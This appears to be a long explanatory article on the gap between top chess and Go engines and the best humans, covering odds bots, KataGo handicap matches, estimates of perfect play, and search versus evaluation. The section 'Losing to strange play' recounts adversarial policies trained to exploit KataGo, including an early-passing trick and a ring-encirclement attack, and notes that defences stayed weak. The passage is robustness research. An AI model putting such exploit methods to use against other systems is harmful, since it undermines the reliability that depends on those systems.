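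A larger test followed on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the bots, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing in a club made cheating much harder than it is online. Playing without a rook, the bot won 18 of 31 games, drew eight and lost five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2,166, which gave it a performance rating of 2,321. The bot moved at blitz speed and ran on a single graphics card while playing up to 12 games at once.

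Nobody beat the bot at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, on a Lichess measure that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's analysis. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90–92%. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their official ratings, because ratings lag behind fast improvement. The bot may therefore have been a little stronger than their ratings suggest.

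The same rook-odds bot had a performance rating of 2,909 against top-50 grandmasters in 59 games, most at 3+2. The difference of nearly 600 points roughly measures the effect of thinking time, though the two groups of opponents were very different. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess the rook-odds bot is an even match for a player rated about 2,400, the usual level of an international master, and the knight-odds bot is an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600.

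Even one extra second per move matters. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match against a bot that gives up its queen in return for the opponent's queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster, played at three minutes with no added time or at similar speeds. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second per move. Since beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, this gave players over a minute more.

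Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2,700, won the prize at 3+1 with a score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32. The bot performed at about 2,580 on the official blitz scale at 3+1 and over 100 points higher at the faster speeds. Part of that difference came from the players' practice, because people who had already faced the bot at the faster speeds played most of the 3+1 games.

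Measured in material, the engines' lead over the very best players is about a rook in blitz and probably less than a knight in a slow game. The slow-game figure is an extrapolation from Kaufman's estimate of 2,600, since none of the world's top ten has played a classical knight-odds match. It also applies to a bot that moves in a second or two while its opponent thinks for minutes. Giving the bot equal time would presumably widen the gap, but how much depends on how quickly the benefit of extra search falls off.

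A knight is a decisive advantage between strong players of similar skill, who often resign after losing one for nothing. An advantage of less than a knight can therefore still be large, though it may sound small beside a lead of 500 to 800 rating points.

### Why a stronger engine can do worse

In 2023, an amateur played Stockfish, the strongest chess engine in the world, under various handicaps to see how large an advantage would make up for weaker play. Readers estimated the amateur's rating at between 1,200 and 1,600, hundreds of points below master level, yet the amateur won with an extra queen. People took this to mean that a large enough advantage in resources defeats any amount of skill, and applied the lesson to whether a superintelligent AI could overcome humanity from a weak starting position.

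The odds bots showed that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of opponent. By March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,550 to break even against the queen-odds bot with five minutes a side and three seconds per move. A typical international master would come out slightly ahead, and a typical FIDE master slightly behind. Stockfish is stronger than the queen-odds bot in a level game, but one Lichess user rated about 2,100 beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try and needed more than fifty games to win once against the queen-odds bot at one minute plus one second per move.

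This is because the programs make different assumptions about their opponents. An ordinary engine chooses the move that leaves it best off if the other side always replies well. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against good replies, so this method does little to separate moves that make the win hard for a person to find from moves that make it easy. The engine may allow piece exchanges that lead to a simple, hopeless endgame.

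Leela's developers first tackled this with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The Czech grandmaster David Navara beat that version 7–3 in a March 2024 match, which Sadler (2024) covered in *GM David Navara*. The developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games between that version and an engine that imitates strong human play, as Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. The network could learn from these games which bad positions a human-like player tends to mishandle.

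Nine months later, the retrained network played Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. At 3+2, the bot scored 80% of the points against Liang, up from 25% against Navara. That is equivalent to a gain of about 430 rating points, though the two samples total only 16 games.

Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional engine, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten of its match games against grandmasters at knight odds with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds per move. The retrained Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same speed with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. That match was unofficial, and Lenderman reportedly started playing too fast after ten games, so the true difference between the two engines is probably smaller.

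The bots avoid even exchanges, which makes sense against any opponent when behind in material. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by nine units to eight than by five to four, because the same deficit matters more when less is left on the board. The bots also keep positions closed or complicated, so that the person has to find many accurate moves in a row. Their opponents lose through both outright blunders and series of small errors, and Kaufman says that a loss usually requires an obvious blunder only at full queen odds.

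In testing, the odds bots were far better than any normal engine at giving odds to programs trained on human games. Kaufman thinks they are also clearly better, though by a smaller margin, at giving odds to conventional engines. So they have learned something about playing from behind in general, as well as about human weaknesses.

Specialising also makes the bots weaker than ordinary Leela at tactics, and they sometimes fail to win endgames they should win. They often accept a draw by repetition when they are still far behind, which makes sense against a grandmaster but gives away half points against weaker players. Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur, lost 11.5–2.5 to the rook-odds bot at 3+2, but drew five of the 14 games. In some of the draws, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. People can also learn to exploit the bots' weaknesses with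 practice. Xiong said that his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the prize.

In a theoretically lost position, the bot still cannot win unless the person makes a mistake, and a strong enough player with enough time makes too few of them. But how much extra material a person needs depends heavily on whether the bot has learned what mistakes people make, which an ordinary rating doesn't measure. Models of human play are still improving. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, October 2026) presents a program that imitates players at every level, including the mistakes they make when short of time. Better imitations could make better training partners for odds bots.

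### How strong would a perfect player be?

If neither side can force a win in chess, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, ratings can't rise forever. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the limit at about 4,000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026), he argues that a sufficiently strong player can always steer the game to a draw, so even an opponent with complete knowledge of chess could do no better than draw. The figure is a guess, and Stockfish 18 had already passed 4,000 on the Fischer Random list six months earlier. A number like this means little unless we know which rating list and form of chess it refers to.

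Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating in chess, has a more careful argument in the notes for a graduate seminar, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent. Suppose Stockfish 17 meets that standard. The Elo formula then limits how far above it anyone can be:

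0.25 = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), so 10^(D/400) = 3 and D = 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191

If Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, no player could be more than about 200 points above it, which puts the maximum in the 3800s. To score 25% without winning any games, Stockfish would have to draw half of them against the best possible opponent. Regan calls this plausible for current engines at two hours a side plus 30 seconds per move, as long as their choice of moves is slightly random. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the program could work out in advance where it goes wrong and steer every game there. Nobody can test the 25% assumption directly, because no such opponent is available.

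Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from the quality of people's moves. Stronger players choose the engine's top move more often and make smaller errors on average, so he extended both trends to perfection. The agreement trend reached 100% at a rating above 5,000, while one version of the error trend reached zero at 3,193, below the level of existing engines. He doesn't trust either figure. The engine that evaluated the moves had a strength of only about 3,100 to 3,200, and top engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time.

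Draw rates offer another way to estimate the rating of perfect play. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the share of draws at different ratings, using both human and engine games, and the line reaches 100% at about 5,200. If chess is a draw, two perfect players would always draw, so this suggests that players below 5,200 still make mistakes. One of Friedel's readers also extrapolated from draw rates, around 2010, but got about 3,800, which is 1,400 points lower, and he now thinks even that may have been slightly too high.

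The highest of the usual estimates comes from search depth. In 2013, Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself while looking 6 to 20 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). Each extra ply added about 66 rating points, and a comparison with grandmasters' play put the 20-ply version at 2,894. If a typical game lasts 80 plies, an engine that could see to the end would look 60 plies further, which gives a rating of about 6,900 (2,894 + 60 × 66.3). But games between computers in one large collection averaged 128 plies, which would raise the rating to about 10,000. The estimate is not worth much because it depends so heavily on the assumed length of a game.

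Both high estimates extend a straight line far beyond the data. Ferreira measured 14 steps of depth and the calculation adds at least 60 more, although an extra ply is likely to help less when the search already covers most of what matters. Draws also compress ratings at the top. If the weaker of two players almost always draws, the stronger one's extra skill adds little to its rating. Regan's method accounts for this and stays close to the strength of a real program, so his figure is the most believable of the three. Its main assumption is still a judgement about an opponent nobody has seen.

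It is also unclear what these estimates measure. A perfect player in the mathematical sense never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. It can choose any move that keeps the draw, which at the start of a game probably means nearly all of them. If it chose at random, it might push a rook's pawn for no reason and reach a position that any grandmaster would dislike, but it would not lose. It would draw almost every game against Stockfish but beat ordinary players less often than Stockfish does, so it could have the lower rating on a list with many weak players.

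A player trying to score as high as possible against a particular opponent would behave more like the odds bots. It would choose the drawing move most likely to provoke a mistake, and would even play a losing move if it knew the opponent couldn't find the refutation. This player would beat Stockfish more often than the random perfect player would, but could lose to the perfect player. Elo can't represent this relationship because it gives each player a single rating. The developer of one leading engine guesses that the ratings of these two kinds of player, measured against Stockfish, would differ by thousands of points.

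Regan's limit covers both kinds, since "every possible opponent" includes one designed to beat Stockfish. His 25% is least certain against that kind of opponent. Leela gained hundreds of points against grandmasters by learning their weaknesses, and nobody knows how many comparable weaknesses Stockfish has. Correspondence players use engines and take an average of five days per move, but they still sometimes lose, so even very long analysis doesn't remove every mistake.

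In ordinary games, the best engines probably have at most a few hundred points left to gain, less than their existing lead over people. They seem to have more room to improve in games against people where they start without one or more of their pieces. According to Kaufman, the best engine of the mid-2010s could barely give a knight to players rated 2,100 in classical chess, and he now considers such a match even at a rating about 500 points higher. He expects the bots that play these odds games to keep improving much faster than engines can in standard chess.

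## How far have Go programs gone past the best players?

Go has a finer handicap system than chess, so handicap games can measure the gap between programs and people more precisely. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. To even out a mismatch, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move.

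Players can convert these stones into points. In a level game, Black moves first and White gets about 7.5 points as compensation. Moving first puts Black half a move ahead, so a whole extra move at the start is worth about 12 to 15 points. If Black starts with two stones on the board and White gets only half a point, Black is about a move and a half ahead. The Go teacher Nate Morse puts that lead at 18 to 18.5 points in an interview with Lantz, in *go lives*. This is a large lead among professionals, whose nine ranks traditionally span only two or three stones in total, compared with about one stone per rank for amateurs.

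### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in games without a handicap in March 2016. An 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, though five games are too few for a reliable figure. In May 2017, a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Later that year, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. On DeepMind's rating scale, the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points above the version that had played Lee, a gap at which the weaker program would be expected to win about one game in 4,000.

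KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, builds on the same method. Volunteers still lend computing power to its training. The network that Husna and Müller tested on solved endgames had a rating of 13,489 on KataGo's own scale. Eelco de Groot (2026), in the TalkChess thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, gives the newest network a provisional 14,156. Under the Elo formula, the newer network should score about 98% against the older one. As with chess engines, these ratings can't be compared directly with human ones.

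### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost on 17 July, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 points on 21 July.

The conditions also favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, according to *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news item from DoNews.

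In the first game, KataGo played a strange move almost immediately. Morse says that Shin took this as a sign that the program would try to exploit him, and played too defensively. Shin then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

In the second game, he chose the "flying knife", one of the longest known opening sequences, which fills much of one corner. He had memorised the correct replies by studying with KataGo. Each memorised move left less of the board where he could lose his lead.

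In the quiet third game, KataGo's opponent started with a 99% chance of winning, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in Hong Kong's 信報. That forecast depends on how well both sides play afterwards, and the same head start had not been enough to win the first game.

Other leading players have done worse with two stones. Ke Jie lost to FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, in 77 moves in January 2018. Lee Sedol won one such game and lost another against the Korean program HanDol in 2019, but he also gave HanDol the usual 7.5 points, so his head start was only about 11 points.

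FineArt regularly gives professionals two handicap stones in casual online games at a minute per move. Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of them, or slightly less against the very best players. Some Go players say that KataGo often beats professionals who take three stones, but these are also casual games.

Three games are too few to establish the right handicap for Shin. If KataGo had a 90% chance of winning each game, Shin would win at least two of the three about 3% of the time, and if it had an 80% chance, about 10% of the time. Two stones therefore seem to have been close to a fair handicap for him under these conditions. Morse considers Shin more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess, so most other professionals would probably need three stones.

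### Why a near-certain winner is worth only two stones

A program can win almost every level game without winning by much. As a made-up example, suppose KataGo would beat Shin by 14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points from game to game. Shin would win only about 1% of level games. With an 18-point head start, he would finish 4 points ahead on average and win about 75%.

The actual margins were about this size. Shin lost about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third, or less than a tenth of a point per move. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* uses these numbers to measure the gap and concludes that the gap depends on style. That is reasonable, but a player who is ahead can also give up points on purpose to keep the position safe. In an even game, Shin would have had no lead to protect and would have had to take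 more risks. He says it is impossible to beat AI on even terms.

Morse thinks that Shin worked out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but was less accurate at judging which of two very different positions was worth more. Such small errors would each lose him a fraction of a point, which fits the margins of the last two games. Shin tried to avoid complicated fights because one misjudgement there can lose a whole group of stones.

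KataGo's lead might be larger than two stones, because most of its training is for games between equals. Like an ordinary chess engine giving odds, it does little to confuse a weaker opponent. Shin said after the match that KataGo would not take low-probability gambles to turn a game around.

KataGo has a handicap mode. In some of its training games, one side searches more than the other, and the network learns to play more aggressively when it has this advantage. Morse says the organisers turned some of these features down for the match. They may turn them up next year and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns.

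Even at full strength, the mode prepares KataGo to play a weaker version of itself, whose mistakes differ from a professional's. In chess, Leela did much better in odds matches after its developers trained it against an engine that imitates strong human players. KataGo's developers released a network that imitates human players in 2024, so a similar experiment in Go looks feasible. It could well show that the best programs can give Shin three stones.

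In 2017 DeepMind said that its newer AlphaGo could give three stones to the version that had beaten Lee, but cautioned that this did not apply to games against people. A program can learn to exploit weaknesses in an earlier version that people may not share.

### How far is KataGo from perfect play?

Professionals have an old saying that a top player would need three stones against God, but three is probably too few. They had no perfect opponent to test the saying on, and most of them seem to need more than two stones against programs that still make mistakes. So if Shin needs two stones against KataGo, KataGo is probably more than one stone short of perfect play, not within one stone as the saying would imply.

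KataGo's games against itself show that it does not play perfectly. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that Black wins some and White wins others. Under fixed rules, perfect play from the same starting position would always produce the same result. The mixed results don't show how large KataGo's errors are, since a one-point mistake can decide a close game.

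KataGo can make large errors on solved endgames. In one puzzle that Haque and colleagues describe, it searched about 200,000 positions without settling on the only winning move. It estimated its chance of winning at 30–34%, although correct play guaranteed a win.

Such mistakes may be small in points, because White wins these puzzles by only half a point and even the smallest slip loses the game. Husna and Müller also tested KataGo on 125 positions in which mathematical theory identifies the most valuable move. With a short search, it kept the win in about 98% of them but found the most valuable move in only 85%. It had particular trouble comparing long corridors of nearly equal value, and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. Nobody can run the same test on the opening or middle game, where larger errors could go unnoticed.

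Another approach is to add up the points that each move in a game loses according to KataGo. By this measure, Shin was between half a stone and a little over one stone worse than KataGo in the games he won. The method cannot show the full distance to perfect play because it misses any mistake that KataGo would also make.

KataGo's recent progress gives a rough idea of how much stronger Go programs might still get. If the margin between two networks had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the stronger one would need an average lead of only 6 points, or about half a stone, to win 98% of games. A gap of hundreds of rating points between top networks may therefore correspond to only a small lead on the board. A reasonable guess is that KataGo is within a stone or two of perfect play.

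### Losing to strange play

KataGo is stronger than human players overall, but it has weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2022, a team that included Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine trained a program specifically to beat KataGo by having it practise against a fixed copy of the network. The resulting attacks won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search and over 97% when it used some search, as Husna and Müller recount.

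An early attack tricked KataGo into ending the game when it was far ahead on the board but would lose under the scoring rules. The newsletter article *Champion Model Is No Go* notes that even a middling player could have countered the attack. Haque and colleagues attribute KataGo's failure to a programming oversight that was easy to fix.

A later attack exploited a deeper problem by letting KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, although a strong human would have seen the danger. Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

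Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program, even though it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. But the attackers could practise against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked, an advantage that a rival outside games might lack. Shin won games in his match without such a trick, playing fairly normal Go.

Wu added positions of this kind to KataGo's training, which helped against the known attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80–90% of games against each one, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. Two years of work had not removed a known weakness, even in a game with simple rules and practically unlimited training data.

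### What people learned from the programs

The programs also showed that professionals had not been playing as well as people can. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice.

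The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose noticeably after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves improved. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes this as rethinking the game.

The players' scores came from a program, so copying a program's moves would raise them. Some of the improvement is clearly imitation. In a 2022 Korean study, Shin Jin-seo's moves matched KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals, and he says studying with KataGo helped him become the world's top player. But imitation still counts as progress if the moves are better, and the programs' record in games without a handicap suggests they are.

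The professionals before 2016 had therefore reached a plateau rather than a human limit. They had full-time careers, strong rivals and centuries of recorded games, but their teachers all had the same mistaken ideas about the opening. On one rating list, Shin is 157 points above Lee's 2016 level, which would give him an expected score of about 71% against Lee at that level. Ratings from different years are hard to compare, so this is only a rough indication of progress.

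The best human still needs a handicap of about two stones against the top programs, even after most of a decade of learning from superhuman play. Part of the reason may be that people cannot always handle the complications that follow the moves they copy, so a move that is best for KataGo can be a poor choice for a person. Shin said that imitating AI moves led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he did better when he built positions in his own style.

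## How much of an engine's strength comes from searching more positions?

Researchers can vary the two parts of a chess or Go engine separately, which they can't do with a grandmaster. One part judges a position, estimating who is winning and often which moves deserve attention. The other part searches, working through possible continuations and applying that judgement to the positions they lead to. Giving an engine more time changes only how much it searches, so the gain in strength measures the value of speed. Improving the judging part while keeping the amount of search the same comes close to measuring the value of deeper cognition.

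### How the two parts work together

Traditional engines such as Stockfish look at each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. The engine scores the position at the end of each line of moves, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move, to score every move it could play now. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work by letting the engine skip the remaining replies to a move once it has found one that refutes it.

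AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and Leela use a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network estimates the result from each position and assigns each move a probability. The program repeatedly follows moves that look promising, or that it has hardly tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its estimate for every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it plays the move it tried most often.

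AlphaGo Zero also combined its network with search when playing its training games (DeepMind, 2017). Search finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network then learns to predict those moves. Part of the network's skill at choosing moves therefore comes from searches run during training.

Good judgement also lets an engine look further ahead in the same time. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so an engine that examined them all would need to search 810,000 positions to see four plies ahead (30^4). If its judgement could safely narrow the choice to three moves in each position, it could see twelve plies ahead by searching 531,441 positions (3^12).

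### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

Engine testers measure the value of speed by playing an engine against a copy of itself that has more time. In October 2021, one tester published the results of thousands of such games. The table shows how many rating points each engine gained when its average time per move doubled.

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
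|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 (2021) | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 (2020) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

The weaker engines gained far more from extra time, and the stronger engines' gains shrank as the time increased. (Stockfish 14's dip to 15 is probably chance.) On its page *Useful data*, the Stockfish project reports the same pattern for search depth. Looking eight plies ahead instead of seven was worth 191 points, but looking eighteen ahead instead of seventeen was worth only 52. This counts against the very high estimates for perfect play, which depend on every extra ply adding about 66 points.

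The project also played Stockfish 17, with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, against Stockfish 14 with increasing amounts of time. From balanced openings, Stockfish 14 was 72 points behind with equal time and 7 behind with eight times as much. Over those three doublings, each added about 21 points. From openings that give one side a clear advantage, which produce fewer draws, each doubling added about 39. In games one-sixth as long, a doubling added 41 points from balanced openings and 61 from unbalanced ones.

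A modern engine therefore gains an estimated 20 to 60 points from each doubling of search, and the newest engines may gain less. In a March 2026 test where about nine in ten games were draws, Stockfish 18 gained 10 points when it went from two processor cores to four.

Making a computer a thousand times faster takes about ten doublings of its speed (2^10 = 1,024). The first four doublings in the table added 112 points for Stockfish 14 and 154 for Dragon. If each of the other six added 24 points, as the last measured doubling did, the totals would be 256 and 298. If each gain were instead a fifth smaller than the one before, the totals would be 183 and 225. Under these assumptions, a thousandfold speed-up would add roughly 180 to 300 points, giving an engine an expected score of 74% to 85% against itself on the old machine. That gap is smaller than the one between Carlsen at his peak and an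 ordinary grandmaster rated 2,500.

The same computer would give Fruit more than 1,100 points if its gains continued. The gain from extra speed depends heavily on how good the player already is.

Extra computing power usually comes from more processors rather than faster ones, and some of the benefit is lost when they share the work. In another Stockfish test, giving one processor eight times as long added 218 points, while eight processors working together for the normal time added 179.

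People seem to gain about as much from a doubling as the weak engines do. Leela's rook-odds bot performed nearly 600 points worse against the players in Jerusalem than against grandmasters in blitz. Over a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had two hours instead of five minutes, which is about 4.6 doublings of thinking time. Each doubling was therefore worth very roughly 130 points to the bot's opponents.

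It makes sense that people gain a lot from more thinking time, because they examine very few positions. But they can't keep doubling that time. Go programs gain rating steadily with each doubling of search, though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says this is unlikely to hold for humans. A thousand times two hours is 83 days, and a person who spent that long on one game would have to sleep and would forget most of the lines.

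### Go networks without search

Researchers can also switch the search off and have the network play its top-ranked move. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero with search had a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. The network alone was much weaker, a difference that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls a "stark gap".

KataGo's figures are more useful here because they show where the best humans fall. *Adversarial Policies* rates KataGo's network without search at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, compared with 3,845 for the world's top player. Searching eight positions per move adds 325 points to the network's rating, and searching 512 instead adds 1,762, for a total of about 4,500.

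KataGo's network was more than 1,000 points below the best human without search, and about 650 points above when it searched 512 positions per move. Each of the six doublings from 8 positions to 512 added about 240 points, several times what a top chess engine gains per doubling. At that rate, KataGo would pass the best human at around 80 positions per move, and the team judged it superhuman at 128, which is a tiny search for a computer.

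These ratings depend on long chains of comparisons between programs. When the same team rated one version of AlphaZero on the human scale, three reference points gave 3,174, 3,419 and 3,813. Errors of that size would not erase the gain from search, but they make the exact point where KataGo overtakes people uncertain.

### Chess networks without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a network to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from ten million online games, taking a twentieth of a second per move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15 billion scores. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the highest, without working through any replies.

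The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other bots. They suggest the gap arises because people resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, because people and bots rarely play each other, and because bots exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The program also used Stockfish to finish games that were already won.

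The team also ran a tournament that rated engines with and without search on one scale. Leela's network was rated 2,292 when it played its first choice, 2,418 when it scored the position after each legal move, and 2,858 with a search of 400 simulations. AlphaZero's corresponding ratings were 1,777, 1,992 and 2,470. The 400-simulation search added about 440 to 690 points, depending on the engine and which method without search it is compared with.

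Later networks are better but have not closed this gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network reached 2,374 when it played its first choice and 2,466 when it scored every move, on a scale that keeps DeepMind's network at 2,299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that training the network on games it played against itself without search added about 17 points to the 2,374 figure. In the same paper, a version trained only on chess puzzles solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but was about 258 points weaker in games.

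Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. Nobody has tested them at classical time limits, and the only reported games outside online blitz are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. "Master" is a safer description. By that description, chess judgement without search is weaker than the best people's, as in Go.

A small search helps so much because the network often already ranks the right move near the top. In the puzzles that the newer Leela network failed, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. Even a brief search of its top two moves could correct many of those errors.

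A network playing without search may still look ahead to some extent. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks compute some future moves internally before they output a move. Both Leela's and DeepMind's networks also learned from programs that searched, and much of the calculation therefore happened before the game began.

### Can more search make up for poor judgement?

Searching more positions sometimes can't make up for poor evaluation, at least not with any realistic amount of computing. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation stayed high for over 100 moves. One of the paper's networks evaluated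 the position just once, rated it a probable draw, and gave 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw.

They chose this example because it makes their network look good, and Stockfish still wins most tournaments. But the example shows how search can fail. If none of the lines the engine can search ends in a visible draw, the engine gives them all the same wrong score.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by better training. Jones used Hex, a game with simple rules that works on a board of any size. Two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. The versions played each other, and the best ones also played a program that plays perfectly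 on boards this small.

Tenfold more training compute could replace about fifteenfold more search, with no loss of strength. If T is the training compute and S is the compute spent on search in play, two programs are therefore about equally strong when they have the same value of

T^1.18 × S

because 10^1.18 is about 15. In this sense the two parts multiply. The trade stops when the search is down to a single position, and neither part helps once play is perfect.

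Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, since a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. But the engine is trained only once and has to search again on every move. Search may therefore be the better use of compute when someone needs one excellent answer, while training is better when they need a billion good ones.

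In the range where strength at Hex was rising steadily, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that a player has the same odds in a simple game where they draw two random numbers, their opponent draws one, and the highest number wins. Winning at Hex may likewise depend mainly on having more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence. Strength also rose smoothly, without the sudden jumps that a key insight might produce. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

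### Faster computers or better programs?

Chess engines improved for decades because computers got faster and software got better. Testers separate the two effects by giving an old engine extra time, which has the same effect as a faster computer, until it plays as well as a new one. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time in very short games and about sixteen times as much in games of a minute or two. Three years of programming therefore improved play as much as two and a half to four doublings of computer speed.

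Over a longer period, better programming contributed at least as much as faster hardware. On the 2021 tester's list, Fruit was about 1,000 points behind Stockfish 14 on the same machine. At 118 points per doubling, Fruit would need about eight and a half doublings in speed to catch up, or roughly 350 times the speed. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they went through eight doublings between 2005 and 2021. That makes the two contributions nearly equal, but both assumptions favour hardware, because Fruit would probably gain less from each doubling before it caught up, and individual processors took longer than two years to double in speed.

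Much of the software gain came from judging positions better. In very fast games on the same machine, Stockfish 15 was 555 to 661 points stronger than Stockfish 7, depending on the openings. The largest step, 174 to 217 points, came with version 12, which added a small neural network to evaluate positions. In Leela, replacing an older network with a newer one added over 100 points to the full engine. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, and its developers measured a gain of at most 20 points for version 17.1.

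Other software gains came from deciding what not to search. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49. The two depths aren't really equivalent, because the newer version skips more lines, but skipping the right lines also takes judgement.

Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second and was only slightly stronger than Kasparov. According to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which uses the engine Fruit as a stand-in for the human, Stockfish needs fewer than 100,000 positions per move to match a top human, less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue examined each second.

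Better software also needed faster hardware. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. A programmer in 1997 with the same ideas would not have had the computing power to find most of the ones that worked.

### What share does each part supply?

Stockfish examines about a million positions per second on one processor core, so it reaches the level of the best humans in about a tenth of a second. Three minutes per move is 1,800 times as long, or nearly eleven doublings, and that extra searching could explain its whole lead of 500 to 800 points in slow chess. But Deep Blue examined far more positions per second than Stockfish does on one core and led Kasparov by only about 60 points, so better judgement could equally explain nearly all of Stockfish's lead.

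Both calculations are correct. Search and judgement multiply, so an engine's strength can't be divided into a share from each, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. In both chess and Go, the network without search is weaker than the best people, as is a fast search with poor enough judgement. The engine's whole lead over the best people therefore depends on having both.

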